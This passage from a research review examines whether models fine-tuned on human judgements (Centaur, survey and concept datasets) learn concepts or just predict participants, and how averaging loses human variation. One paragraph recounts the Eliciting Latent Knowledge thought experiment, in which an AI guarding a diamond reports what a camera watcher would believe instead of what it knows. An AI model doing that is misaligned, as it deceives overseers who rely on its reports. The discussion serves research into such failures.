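People wrote the matching and contradicting sentences in those triplets, so the triplets are closer to human judgement data than the word sets are. Training on them also produced far larger gains, though it directly trains the vectors for the kind of comparison used in the tests. Even the damaged model recovered fully, so the low scores before this training probably had more to do with how easily similarity could be read from the vectors than with what the models had learned about meaning.

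## Has the model learned the concept or the answers?

A model that does well on new words after fine-tuning may have learned how people apply a concept, or only how participants answer that type of question. Testing it on more questions of the same type can't distinguish these two possibilities, because the model would give the same answers in either case.

### Many rules fit the same judgements

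Suppose a researcher asks people which of 12 foods are vegetables, fine-tunes a model on the answers, and then uses it to classify eight more foods. A rule can match all 12 answers and classify the other eight in any combination, so 2⁸ = 256 rules fit the data perfectly. A perfect score on the 12 foods therefore doesn't show which rule the model learned. That depends on its earlier training and on the fine-tuning method. Earlier training usually helps, since a model trained on millions of recipes is unlikely to classify foods by whether their names contain an R.

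A model can fit any set of human judgements by learning to predict what participants would say, including their mistakes. If a fifth of participants call a whale a fish, a model that predicts their answers gives "fish" a probability of 20%, and its average surprise is 0.72 bits. A model that firmly classifies whales as mammals might give "fish" 1%, for an average surprise of 1.34 bits. Training on these answers reduces average surprise, so it pushes a model towards predicting participants, even if the model started with a better understanding of what a fish is.

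The same thing happens in real data. In one experiment, people learned from feedback whether shapes belonged to category K or E. The preprint *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024) includes a transcript in which big shapes were K and small ones were E. The participant got 13 of the first 16 answers wrong before starting to learn the rule. The transcript gives the correct category after every answer, but training teaches the model to predict only what the participant pressed. A model that worked out the rule at once and applied it would mispredict most of these early answers.

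The 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, explores this problem with a thought experiment. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and people check on the diamond through a camera. They have trained the AI to answer questions about the vault, using cases where they were sure of the answer. A thief then steals the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. The AI has enough information to work out that the diamond is gone, but people see nothing wrong. If the AI learned to report what it has worked out, it will answer that the diamond is gone. If it learned to predict what a person watching the camera would believe, it will answer that the diamond is safe. The report calls the second kind of model a human simulator. Both kinds would have answered the training questions correctly.

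Simulating people is less of a problem for concept use, because people's usage is the target. A model that could predict people's judgements in every situation would match human usage, except where the raters had missed something or made a mistake they would take back. A more immediate risk is that the model predicts people's judgements only when a question looks like part of an experiment, and applies different concepts elsewhere.

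### What Centaur can predict

Centaur is the best-known attempt to train a model to predict participants in general. Binz, Akata and colleagues added adapters to Llama 3.1 70B and trained them on Psych-101, a collection of transcripts from 160 experiments in which 60,092 people made 10.7 million choices (*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, 2025). The adapters have 0.15% as many weights as the base model. Most of the experiments are about learning and decision-making, such as choosing between slot machines, but a few are about concepts, including the shape categories above and odd-one-out choices among the THINGS objects.

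The table gives the average surprise at people's answers, so lower is better. Scores use natural logarithms, so 0.44 means that the person's actual answer typically got a probability of e^−0.44, or 64%. The last column is for specialised models, each of which psychologists designed for one kind of task.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
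| of which: THINGS odd-one-out | 0.81 | 1.14 | 0.83 |
| New cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

The test with a new cover story used a game in which people travel by magic carpet. Centaur had been trained on the same game with spaceships. The three-option test extended a familiar choice between two slot machines. The logic questions came from an American law school admissions test, and the researchers had deliberately kept logical reasoning out of the training data. Binz and colleagues also tried six other new experiments. Centaur predicted people's responses significantly better than Llama in five, including moral dilemmas and a category-learning task with everyday objects, but not in the sixth, a long sequential decision task.

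The odd-one-out result is the most relevant to concepts. With three options, uniform guessing scores 1.10, so Llama did slightly worse than guessing, while Centaur gave the chosen object a typical probability of 45%. Centaur can't have memorised most of the answers, because people have judged so few of the possible triplets that most in the test must have been new. But the cognitive model did nearly as well using only 16 numbers for each object, fitted to people's choices. Centaur could therefore have reached its score without learning anything that applies beyond the 1,854 objects. A test on objects left out of training would be more informative, because the cognitive model has no numbers for a new object, whereas Centaur might be able to use what Llama had already learned about it.

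Centaur also seems able to predict participants' wrong answers in a transcript without giving more wrong answers when asked a question directly. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common false beliefs, it did somewhat better than Llama, although its training had rewarded it for predicting people's mistakes. Its scores on general tests of knowledge and mathematics hardly changed.

This is reassuring about side effects, but it also suggests that fine-tuning may have barely changed the concepts Centaur uses outside experiments. Brain recordings of five people reading short sentences provide similar evidence. Centaur's internal vectors predicted them only marginally better than Llama's did, with an average gain in correlation of 0.007.

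### Earlier answers as a shortcut

When Centaur predicts a choice, its prompt includes all of that person's earlier choices. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, a 2025 preprint by Xie and Zhu, argues that much of Centaur's advantage over cognitive models comes from patterns in these choices. Centaur beat the cognitive models even when the prompt described no task. On other tasks, it did worse than the cognitive models when the researchers removed the earlier choices.

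Binz and colleagues had found something similar when they estimated noise ceilings for two experiments, one about lotteries and one about whether to take money now or more money later. Centaur scored well above both ceilings, which is possible because they were calculated as if each answer were independent of the others. When it couldn't see the earlier answers, it did only about as well as the cognitive models, reaching roughly half the ceiling.

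A good predictor should use a person's earlier choices, since someone who has turned down ten gambles will probably turn down the eleventh. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that the comparison was also somewhat unfair to the cognitive models. Psychologists usually fit these models to each person separately, but here each model had one set of parameters for everyone. Still, a model that mainly continues people's habits would help little with a single new case, such as one insurance claim, where it has no earlier answers to use.

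Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, changed Centaur's prompts in four tasks. In one task, people choose whether to plant trees that vary in leaves and branches. They learn from the points they earn which trees grow best in each of two gardens. Liu and Ding removed the instructions, replaced them with an order always to answer "J", or removed everything except the person's choices. Each change made Centaur's predictions less accurate. Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or misleading, and on two tasks when only the choices remained. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

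I'd be too quick to accept that conclusion from these tests alone.

Without the instructions, the text still records how many points each tree earned, so a careful reader could work out the task. The transcript shows the participant ignoring the order to answer "J", so a good predictor should ignore it too. The order would be a better test before the participant's first answer, when the transcript doesn't yet show them ignoring it.

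Beating the cognitive models is also a low standard on these tasks, which are the four where Centaur's lead was largest. In the gardening task, the cognitive model scored 0.91, which is worse than the 0.69 that a coin toss between planting and not planting would score.

Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained 14 smaller models on Psych-101. They then replaced what people saw, and the feedback they received, with generic placeholders, while keeping the prompts' layout and people's choices. This destroyed 75.7% of the information the models had learned and made their predictions worse than chance, so earlier choices alone can't explain how well these models normally predict people. The figure may overstate how much the models use the prompts' content, though. Missing information alone should only reduce predictions to chance, so the unfamiliar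 placeholders probably caused errors of their own.

The shortcut also matters less for odd-one-out choices than for gambling. Knowing that someone picked the fox from a tablet, a fox and a vent tells us little about what they would pick from a kite, a flan and a jar. Most of Centaur's improvement on the odd-one-out task must come from the objects or from learning the answer format.

### New people and new experiments

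Oh and Gobet's results also show how little a test on new people can reveal if the experiments are familiar to the model. On familiar experiments, a fine-tuned model with 0.6 billion weights could match their reproduction of Centaur, which has 70 billion. All 14 fine-tuned models beat the best model without fine-tuning, Qwen3 14B, on these experiments, but only three beat it on 18 new ones. The eight models they compared most closely scored between 0.51 and 0.54 on familiar experiments and between 0.79 and 1.03 on new ones, where lower scores are better. A small model can evidently learn how people answer in particular experiments without learning much that applies to other experiments.

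Centaur does score better than its comparison model on new experiments. The average effect size is 0.28, with a standard error of 0.10. Assuming bell curves as before, a randomly chosen score from Centaur would be better than one from the comparison model about 58% of the time. Binz and colleagues do not discuss the shortcut criticism in the Psych-201 paper, but this result comes closest to a reply. It shows that Centaur learned more than the answers to 160 experiments. It does not rule out the shortcut, because new experiments also include earlier answers, and a habit of relying on them would carry over.

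Predicting someone's next choice is also easier than behaving like them. Suppose a person presses A 55 times, notices that B now pays better, and presses B 45 times. The rule "same as last time" correctly predicts 98 of the last 99 choices. But a model that used this rule to make its own choices would press A forever.

Namazova and colleagues tested Centaur on a game where the better option switched halfway through. Centaur predicted the choices of a simple learning model, not of people, better than Llama did, but it adapted less well when it played the game itself. In some runs it never switched at all. Centaur also did poorly on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in its training data. The test requires people to work out from feedback whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number, and to adjust when the rule changes without warning. Centaur made substantially more errors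 than people, both by sticking to old rules and by abandoning correct ones.

Binz and colleagues had reported more human-like behaviour when Centaur played by itself. In a slot-machine game, it earned about as many points as people did (54.1 against 52.8) and explored unfamiliar options to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues tested the same game and found that, unlike people, Centaur did not explore more when it had more choices left. The teams used different measures, which may explain part of the disagreement.

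Other critics object to treating Centaur as a theory of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that its success is unsurprising, because the same kind of network also finds regularities in weather and protein structures. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions whether reproducing people's behaviour is evidence of similar mechanisms. These objections matter less for concept use, because a model could apply "vegetable" exactly as people do through very different mechanisms.

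### Two smaller tests of transfer

Zemla and Castro, in *Fine-tuning Semantic Vectors With Semantic Fluency Data* (2025), tested whether training on one use of a concept helps with another. They used lists from 63 people, who named as many members as they could of 27 categories, such as birds or vegetables, with thirty seconds for each category. People tend to name similar things in a row, such as "lion, tiger, cat". For each category, the researchers adjusted how much each of the 300 numbers in a word's vector counted towards similarity, without changing the numbers themselves, so that similarity better predicted which word came next.

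The adjusted weights captured something real about the lists. When tested on lists from a person left out of training, they identified the right category 40.5% of the time, against 3.6% by chance. But they did not convincingly improve predictions of people's similarity ratings for pairs of things. The predictions got slightly better for fruit and much worse for vegetables.

Zemla and Castro suggest that the two tasks draw on different features. "Wolf" comes to mind soon after "dog", but someone rating a wolf and an orca may consider that both hunt in packs. People also tend to list common words, and the most successful version of the method used vectors whose length partly reflects how common a word is. The weights may therefore reflect which words come to mind easily as well as which things are alike. The study used an older type of word vector and little data per category, so a language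 model might transfer better. De Deyne and colleagues did find that training on word associations improved predictions of similarity.

*Ranking Entities along Conceptual Space Dimensions with LLMs* (2024) had more success. The researchers wanted models to rank things by perceptual and subjective features, such as how sweet a food is, but few human rankings of this kind exist, so they trained the models on features with more available data. This improved rankings by perceptual and subjective features too, but only to some extent, and the best results required some features of those kinds in the training data. Models can evidently apply what they learn about ranking in general to new features, but this doesn't fully replace training on judgements about the feature in question. This fits with Wu and colleagues' finding that multiple-choice training didn't improve ratings much.

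### Results that would tell the two apart

The most useful tests are those where a model that has learned the concept should answer differently from one that has learned only how participants respond.

| Test | If the model learned the concept | If it learned only the answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ask which item is least similar instead of most similar | Its choice changes | Its choice stays the same |
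| Change a fact that matters, such as filling Belinda's bathtub with water instead of paint | Its verdict changes as people's verdicts do | Its verdict follows the familiar wording |
| Remove the person's earlier answers | Most of the gain from training remains | Most of the gain disappears |
| Use objects that appeared in no training question | The gain remains | The gain disappears |
| Ask it to list or sort things instead of rating them | It improves at these tasks too | Only its ratings improve |

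The model should also take every test before fine-tuning, because it may already pass some of them. People should take the tests too, especially the last one. If people's lists predict their similarity ratings poorly, as Zemla and Castro's explanation implies, a model that fails to transfer between those tasks may be behaving as people do.

A model that could simulate people in every situation would pass all five tests, and for most purposes that would be enough. To find out whether a model is simulating the raters or applying the concept, a researcher would have to give it information that the raters lacked. In the story about the host who bans shoes to keep the floor clean, for example, the raters might read only that a guest's boots look spotless, while the model also reads that the soles are muddy. During training, such extra details would never affect the right verdict, so both kinds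 of model would fit the data equally well. In the test, a model that applies the rule's purpose would answer that the guest broke the rule, while one that simulates the raters would answer that the guest did not.

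## What is lost when people's answers are averaged?

A model can match human usage only to the extent that people use concepts in the same way, and they do so less than one might expect. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) asked 1,799 people in the US about ten animals or ten politicians. Each participant got one target, such as a finch, and said which of two others, such as a whale and a penguin, was more like it. The questions covered all 36 pairs of the remaining nine, and each question came up twice.

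People repeated their own answer 88% of the time, so they weren't guessing. The researchers put agreement between different people at only 50%, and conclude that two people are as likely to disagree as to agree. But the 50% can't be a plain rate of agreement, because the researchers report values as low as 33% for some words. If a share p of people choose one of two options, two random people agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is never below 50%. People surely agreed more than half the time.

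To estimate how many concepts lay behind the answers, the researchers grouped people who answered alike. Predictions improve with more groups, from poor with a single group to perfect with one per person, but a separate group for each person explains nothing. The clustering method therefore adds a group only if the better predictions outweigh a penalty for having another group. It also assumes that two members of a group will differ on about 12% of questions, as one person's answers do when they answer twice, so occasional slips shouldn't create new groups.

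With up to 100 people per word, the method found 5 to 13 groups for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. Some concepts are presumably too rare to turn up in such a small sample, so the researchers borrowed a formula that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have missed:

estimated total = groups found + [(n − 1)/n] × f₁²/(2f₂)

Here n is the number of people, f₁ is the number of groups with one member and f₂ is the number with two. If 100 people fall into ten groups, four with one member and two with two, the estimate is 10 + 0.99 × 16/4, or about 14. The study used a version of this formula that can give a slightly higher estimate. The researchers conclude that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty variants.

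Counting variants can exaggerate how much people differ, because most people may hold the same one. Two random people share a variant 64% of the time if one variant covers 80% of people and ten others cover 2% each, but only 9% of the time if all eleven are equally common. In the study, this probability ranged from about 14% to 70% for animals and from 13% to 33% for politicians. Celeste Kidd, the senior author, put it at around 12% for penguins in Scientific American's *People Differ Widely in Their Understanding of Even a Simple Concept*, slightly below the published range. Participants were mostly unaware of the variation. They expected about two-thirds of other people to agree with them, even on answers that almost nobody else gave.

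### Do varied answers mean separate concepts?

Some of the variation may arise because the question leaves open which kind of similarity to judge. A penguin is like a chicken because both are birds, and like a whale because both swim. Someone who decides at the start to judge by habitat will answer consistently throughout the session, so the method will separate them from someone who judges by kind, even if both know the same things about penguins. Testing the same people again a few weeks later, or telling them which kind of similarity to judge, would show how many of the groups remain.

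The second experiment avoids this problem but has another. 1,000 people answered yes or no to 105 adjectives for two animals or two politicians, and the method found similar numbers of groups (6 to 11 for animals). Most people agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but they split on whether seals are graceful. The researchers acknowledge that these people may disagree about the word "graceful" rather than about seals. People also disagreed about whether penguins are heavy. That could be a disagreement about the word too, but Kidd suggests a simpler reason, that few of them have ever lifted a penguin.

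The method also assumes that people fall into distinct groups. If concepts vary by degree, as height does, it will still divide people into groups, and more questions will let it draw finer divisions. The researchers expect that more questions would reveal more variants, but this is consistent with both distinct groups and continuous variation. The estimate of "ten to thirty" therefore partly reflects how many questions they asked. On the view that a concept is separate from the information a person stores about it, people who disagree about a penguin's weight have the same concept but different beliefs.

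These objections matter less for training a model. Whatever the explanation, people's answers differ in ways that are stable at least within a session, and the training target determines what a model learns from those differences.

### The mean, the majority and the distribution

Suppose half of people rate "penguins are heavy" 1 out of 5 and the other half rate it 5. A researcher who trains a model to predict a number usually minimises the squared error. If the model answers x, its average loss is:

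½(x − 1)² + ½(x − 5)² = (x − 3)² + 4

The loss is lowest at x = 3, the mean, which is nobody's view. For any set of ratings, the loss is lowest at the mean, because the average squared error equals the squared distance between the prediction and the mean plus the variance of the ratings, and the prediction affects only the first term.

A table of averages also hides the split. Penguins get a 3, the same as an animal that everyone rates as middling, and no training method can recover the difference from that number. A model that learns to write the averages as text, as GPT-4o-mini did with the Lancaster norms, would learn to write "3" with confidence for both animals.

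Training on majority labels teaches a model the most common answer, as in the earlier example of the candle, lamp and soap. If 51 of 100 people choose 1 and 49 choose 5, the label is 1, and the model is trained without the other 49 answers. If two people switched from 1 to 5, the label would become 5.

Training on each person's answer with cross-entropy teaches the response distribution, as the candle example also showed. To see why, let pᵢ be the share of people who give answer i, and qᵢ the model's probability for it. The average surprise splits into two parts:

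−Σ pᵢ log₂ qᵢ = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ + D(P‖Q)

The first term on the right depends only on people's answers. The second is the divergence between people's shares and the model's probabilities, which is zero when they are equal and positive otherwise. So a model with no information about who is answering does best by giving 1 and 5 a probability of 50% each.

Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) compared these targets in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions* by training Llama 2 7B on 3,229 questions from the Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans. The table gives the earth mover's distance from people's answers on about 500 other Pew questions and on 133 questions from a different survey.

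| Training target | Other Pew questions | Different survey |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.173 | 0.206 |
| Majority answer | 0.163 | 0.178 |
| Individual answers, 50 per question | 0.110 | 0.130 |
| Individual answers, 100 per question | 0.107 | 0.123 |
| Full distribution | 0.106 | 0.121 |
| *Same probability for every option* | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| *Fresh human sample* | 0.031 | 0.033 |

Training on the majority answer left the model only slightly better than giving every option the same probability. Training on individual answers and training on the full distribution have the same optimum in theory, and they scored almost the same. Rounding the share of people who gave each answer to the nearest fiftieth or hundredth could explain the small differences, though the researchers think otherwise.

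A researcher who checks only the mean could miss such failures. In *Beyond Averages*, Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared models with people in a 2010 Korean experiment on buying instant noodles. The experiment's data had never been public. Models that matched people's averages well could still match the distribution of people's answers less closely than a baseline that ignored the experimental conditions and always gave the pooled human distribution.

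### Correct shares, impossible people

A model can match the distribution of people's answers to every question and still combine those answers in ways that no person does. Huang, Li and Shao (2026), in *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*, prove this with two yes-or-no questions. To apply their proof to penguins, suppose half of people think that penguins are heavy and hard to lift, and the other half think neither. A model could make half of its simulated people answer "heavy but easy to lift" and the other half "light but hard to lift". It would match the 50% split on each question, but none of its simulated people would give the same pair of answers as a real person. The Jensen-Shannon distance between the model's distribution of answer pairs and people's would be 1, the maximum.

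A model that tosses a separate coin for each question, as in the earlier example of tomatoes and cucumbers, does less badly because half of its simulated people are consistent. But with ten such questions, only one in 512 would be consistent.

The same thing happens with real surveys. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), drawing each answer independently, according to the share of people who gave it, was the best simple method for matching distributions and the worst for matching correlations between answers to different questions. Models can also make these correlations too strong, as happened with simulated philosophers in a study cited by *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026). That paper also reports that in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, neither prompting nor fine-tuning reproduced the correlations in the World Values Survey.

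### Models vary less than people

In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) tested whether ten open models with 7 billion weights vary as people do. The models came in five pairs, and one model in each pair had been trained further on preferences between answers.

For the first task, people had twice chosen the colour they most associated with each of 199 words, such as "chalk" and "obligation". For each word, the researchers compared the distance between one person's two choices with the distance between different people's choices. If everyone had the same vague association, the two distances would be about equal. For people, the gap between them averaged 15.82 on the researchers' scale of perceived difference, and no model's gap was as large. For "fame", people chose a wide range of colours, while the models tended towards gold.

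In the second task, Murthy and colleagues gave the models Marti and colleagues' similarity questions and used the same clustering method to estimate the probability that a simulated population held more than one concept of each animal or politician. For people, they report probabilities of 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Most models scored well below the human figures. The abstract states that no model reached human-like diversity, but on this task a few models without preference training reached the human figure. The human figures are hard to reconcile with Marti and colleagues' study, which put the probability of a single shared concept near zero for every word, but comparisons between models don't depend on them.

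Preference training usually reduced variety on both tasks or left it about the same. The main exception was the pair based on Google's Gemma. Only one of the ten models had learned from people's preferences, and its partner, the base version of Llama 2, gave too many unusable answers to count in either task. The evidence therefore comes from the remaining pairs, which all tested training on preferences produced by other AI models.

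These are small, old models, but newer ones have a similar problem. *Sample What You Say* (2026) describes findings that instruction-tuned models collapse to one answer when asked to draw at random from a distribution, and that each stage of post-training makes this worse. The same models can describe the distribution correctly. So a researcher who wants to know how people's answers split may do better to ask a model for the percentages than to sample its answers many times.

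### Personas and personal details

Murthy and colleagues also tried to make their models more varied. They raised the temperature and started prompts with a persona that gave details such as a person's race, gender, home town, age and job. For comparison, they started other prompts with an unrelated Wikipedia sentence or a scrambled one. These sentences increased variety more than the personas did, so much of the personas' effect may have been noise.

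The simulated people disagreed with one another at least as much as real people do, but they rarely fell into groups with consistent views. Real people's answers vary more about politicians than about animals, but the simulated people's answers mostly did not. A high temperature can give a model a human-like spread of answers to one question, but it can't make each simulated person hold a consistent view.

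Real personal details don't help much either. Binz and colleagues put a short interview before each Psych-201 transcript, giving the participant's age, gender, nationality, education, clinical diagnosis and questionnaire results where these were available. The effect on how well the models predicted that person's answers ranged from d = −0.02 to 0.02, depending on the model. Even at 0.02, a randomly chosen score with the details would be better than one without them only 50.6% of the time, assuming bell curves as before. The effect was just as small in experiments on development, where age affects behaviour.

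One reason may be that the transcripts also contain the person's earlier answers, which are probably more informative than their age. Details such as age might help more with someone's first answer, when the model has no earlier answers to use.

### Training on the distribution

Fine-tuning on response distributions helps much more than prompting. In Suh and colleagues' main experiment, each prompt named one of 22 groups, such as people living in the South, and training moved the model's probabilities towards that group's answers. On new Pew questions, the distance between the model's probabilities and the group's answers fell from 0.138 to 0.094 for Llama 3 70B. For Llama 2 7B, training closed 47% of the gap between the model before fine-tuning and a fresh human sample. It closed 43% for groups absent from the training data, such as people aged 18 to 29, so the model hadn't just memorised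 how each group tends to answer.

More data would probably help, but slowly. A quarter of the training data produced about three-quarters of the improvement. The researchers extrapolate that 25 times as much data would reduce Mistral 7B's distance from 0.096 to 0.07, which is still more than twice the human figure.

The results also support starting from a base model when the goal is to match the distribution of people's answers. Before training, the chat version of Llama 2 7B scored 0.308, far worse than giving every option the same probability, because it put most of its probability on one option. After training, it nearly matched the trained base model on Pew questions (0.109 against 0.106) but not on the other survey (0.148 against 0.121).

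Part of such gains comes from making the model less confident. Jo trained Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, on similar survey questions. Its average distance from people was 0.22 before training and 0.13 on new questions afterwards. Choosing the best single temperature for the untrained model reduced the distance to 0.17, so more than half of the improvement didn't require teaching the model anything about particular questions.

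All of these are opinion surveys with a handful of options. Jo also tried something closer to concepts, using questions from the game show *Family Feud*. For example, when asked "Besides books, name something people read", 49 of 100 people said magazines and 43 said newspapers. Jo measured the total variation distance between the model's answers and people's, which is the share of answers that would have to change to make the two distributions equal. Training reduced it only from about 0.74 to 0.67 on new questions. The trained model still gave none of the human answers on about 20% of new questions, down from 30%.

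Jo trained a tiny model on only a tenth of the 8,714 questions. De Deyne and colleagues' larger model came close to the human distribution of word associations, so a model can approximate people's open-ended answers. Jo's model lost its creative ability because of the *Family Feud* training. When asked for a joke, it gave the set-up and stopped before the punchline, probably because it had learned to give very short answers.

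### Learning from individual people

Naming a group helps a model predict distributions, even though personal details hardly help it predict individuals. These findings are compatible because a real difference between groups can be of little use in predicting any one member's answer. Suppose that, in two equally large groups, 60% of one and 50% of the other say that penguins are heavy. A model that knows only the overall share would give "yes" a probability of 55% for everyone. Learning each group's share would correct its predicted distributions by five percentage points, but would lower its average log loss on individual answers by less than 0.01 bits.

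Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, tested which information about a rater helps a model predict that person's ratings. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people, who had judged texts for politeness, offensiveness, intimacy, sentiment or safety. They gave some copies of the model only the text. Others also got the rater's age, gender, race and education, an arbitrary number identifying the rater, or both.

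When the model predicted how raters from its training data would rate new texts, the raters' personal details helped a little and their identifying numbers helped much more. Using both worked no better than using the numbers alone. Neither helped for raters who were not in the training data.

The personal details had mostly helped the model identify individual raters. They helped most with raters whose combination of age, gender, race and education was unique in the data, and brought no consistent gain for common combinations. The model had learned how particular people rate politeness, but almost nothing about how others with the same demographics rate it. Orlikowski and colleagues note that an earlier study by Eve Fleisig and others found that personal details helped and identifying numbers hurt, so the result may depend on the dataset or the type of model.

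Identifying raters by number also improved the match with the distribution of ratings, mainly on texts that people disagreed about, so it is worth keeping individual records even if nobody wants to simulate a particular rater. But a number doesn't help with a new person. The model needs some of that person's answers, so Centaur's reliance on earlier answers seems less of a fault. If someone has said that a penguin is more like a whale than a chicken, a model of that person should use that answer when predicting whether they will group seals with fish.

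Huang and colleagues combine this idea with training on distributions. They fine-tune one model on single questions, to learn how common each answer is. They fine-tune a second on whole questionnaires, with the questions in random order, to predict each answer from the same person's previous ones. The second model then generates 16 complete questionnaires for each simulated person. A final step keeps the answers within each questionnaire together but weights the questionnaires so that the overall share of each answer matches the first model's prediction. For example, if penguins were rated heavy and hard to lift in 60% of the questionnaires and neither in the other 40%, and the first model predicted an even split, each questionnaire in the first group would get a weight of 0.83 and each in the second a weight of 1.25.

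The table gives results for Qwen3.5 9B on questions about personal values from the European Social Survey, in countries that were not in the training data. The first two columns are Jensen-Shannon divergences. Cronbach's alpha measures how strongly people's answers to related questions correlate.

| Method | Error on single questions | Error on combinations | Error in alpha |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
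| No training | 0.084 | 0.175 | 0.625 |
| Single questions | 0.014 | 0.039 | 0.493 |
| One question after another, in fixed order | 0.045 | 0.049 | 0.089 |
| Combined method | 0.014 | 0.009 | 0.028 |

Training on single questions got the shares right but left the simulated people incoherent, while answering in sequence made them coherent but got the shares wrong. The combined method did well on both. It also worked with only 1,000 training respondents, with an error in alpha of 0.066, compared with 0.406 for training on single questions. This is encouraging for research on concepts, where few datasets are as large as a national survey.

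Huang and colleagues' method needs two rounds of fine-tuning, and they tested it only on closed-ended questions about personal values, teachers' confidence and consumer purchases. A Gaussian copula, a standard statistical technique that uses no language model, can also reproduce the share of people who give each answer and the correlations between answers, and it has matched the best language models at simulating respondents. But the copula needs people's answers to the same questions. When both the questions and the countries were new, Huang and colleagues' method still had the lowest error on combinations of answers, though that error rose from 0.009 to 0.045.

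## Whose answers are in the data, and can a skewed sample be corrected?

The people whose answers make up the main datasets are mostly paid online workers and volunteers, many of them American. Researchers can partly correct a skewed sample by giving more weight to answers from underrepresented groups, but only if they know which groups people belong to and have enough people from each.

### Who took part

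The table combines details from *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets*, *The Lancaster Sensorimotor Norms* and the English Small World of Words project. Mechanical Turk is an Amazon website where people do short tasks for pay.

| Dataset | People | Recruitment | Country and language | Mean age | Education |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| THINGS odd-one-out choices | 12,340 | Mechanical Turk | Not given | 36.7 (missing for 42%) | Not given |
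| Lancaster norms | 3,500 | Mechanical Turk | English as first language, country not given | 34.9 | Not given |
| English Small World of Words | 88,722 | Volunteers, through social media, e-mail and university websites | Native speakers from the US (50%), UK (13%), Canada (11%), Australia (5%) | 36 | 81% have a degree (known for 40% of people) |

The THINGS researchers let workers report their gender and ethnicity, and later their age, but did not ask about country or education. Workers could take part as often as they liked, so a few very active people may have made a large share of the 4.7 million choices. A correction for this sample should therefore use each group's share of the answers, which may differ a lot from its share of the people.

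The Lancaster researchers accepted only experienced workers with very high approval ratings. They also discarded a completed word list if the worker's ratings of five control words, such as "honey" and "republic", hardly correlated with earlier ratings. This check removes careless workers, but it could also remove people who use the words unusually. It can't have had much effect, since the researchers discarded only 72 of more than 32,000 lists because of it.

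The share of graduates among the Small World of Words volunteers is about twice that among American adults. The project recorded the volunteers' countries and native languages, which allowed Liu and colleagues to train on American answers alone. It also standardised the data on American English, for example by keeping "color" and "airplane" as cues and dropping "colour" and "aeroplane".

Other data used for training or testing are similar. Americans judged the insurance stories and the emotional situations described earlier. Binz and colleagues write that Psych-101, Centaur's training data, is strongly biased towards people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries. Its successor, Psych-201, records age and nationality and includes more cross-cultural experiments. One of these covers 11 countries, but it tests how people learn from rewards, so it provides little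 evidence about concepts. Psychology in general has the same problem. According to *Global minds and local contexts*, 68% of the samples in the field's leading journals came from the US, and 67% did in a count more than a decade later.

Answers also go out of date. The English word associations were collected from 2011 to 2018, and Liu and colleagues warn that such data miss later changes. Since the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, "zoom" and "mask" probably bring different words to mind.

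### Do groups use concepts differently?

For basic concepts, the differences between languages seem small. In *Semantic similarity across languages reflects neurocognitive dimensions shaped by climate*, Fu, Chu and colleagues (2026) asked 253 speakers of eight languages to rate how strongly 207 concepts relate to 13 dimensions, such as colour, touch, emotion and number. About 66% of the variance in the ratings was shared across languages, and only 4% was specific to a language. The remaining 30% presumably reflects individual differences and random error.

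This suggests that a model trained on one country's ratings would do reasonably well in another, as Wu and colleagues found when they trained on English ratings and tested on Dutch ones. But the 4% is probably too low for vocabulary in general, because the 207 concepts come from the Swadesh list, a set of basic words, like "sun", that nearly every language has. There were also only about 32 people per language, all from cities.

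Some individual words differ much more. Liu and colleagues report that Americans associate "red" with danger, stopping and anger, while Chinese people associate it with happiness, celebration and luck. They also cite a study in which Indians linked "health" to wealth and Americans linked it to being sick. Even words that look easy to translate can be related to different concepts in different languages. *Beyond English* reports that "anger" is closest to wrath and rage in English, closer to envy in the Nakh-Daghestanian languages of the Caucasus, and more closely tied to pride in Austronesian languages.

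It can be hard to tell whether such differences come from language, culture or something else about the people in the sample. *The cross-linguistic comparison of perceptual strength norms* examined Korean and English ratings of how strongly people perceive things through the senses. The 48 people who rated Korean words came through a university website and had an average age of 27, while the 173 native English speakers came from Mechanical Turk and had an average age of 40. A difference between their ratings could therefore reflect age or recruitment as well as language. The study also asked 55 Koreans to rate English words, which helps separate the effect of language from the effect of the raters' background.

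Word associations can vary with age, even among speakers of the same language. Dubossarsky, De Deyne and Hills, in *Quantifying the Structure of Free Association Networks Across the Life Span*, analysed the word associations of more than 8,000 people aged 10 to 84. The network of associations became more tightly structured as people grew up, then loosened in later life. A model fitted to people in their thirties would probably match teenagers and pensioners less well.

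### Reference and knowledge

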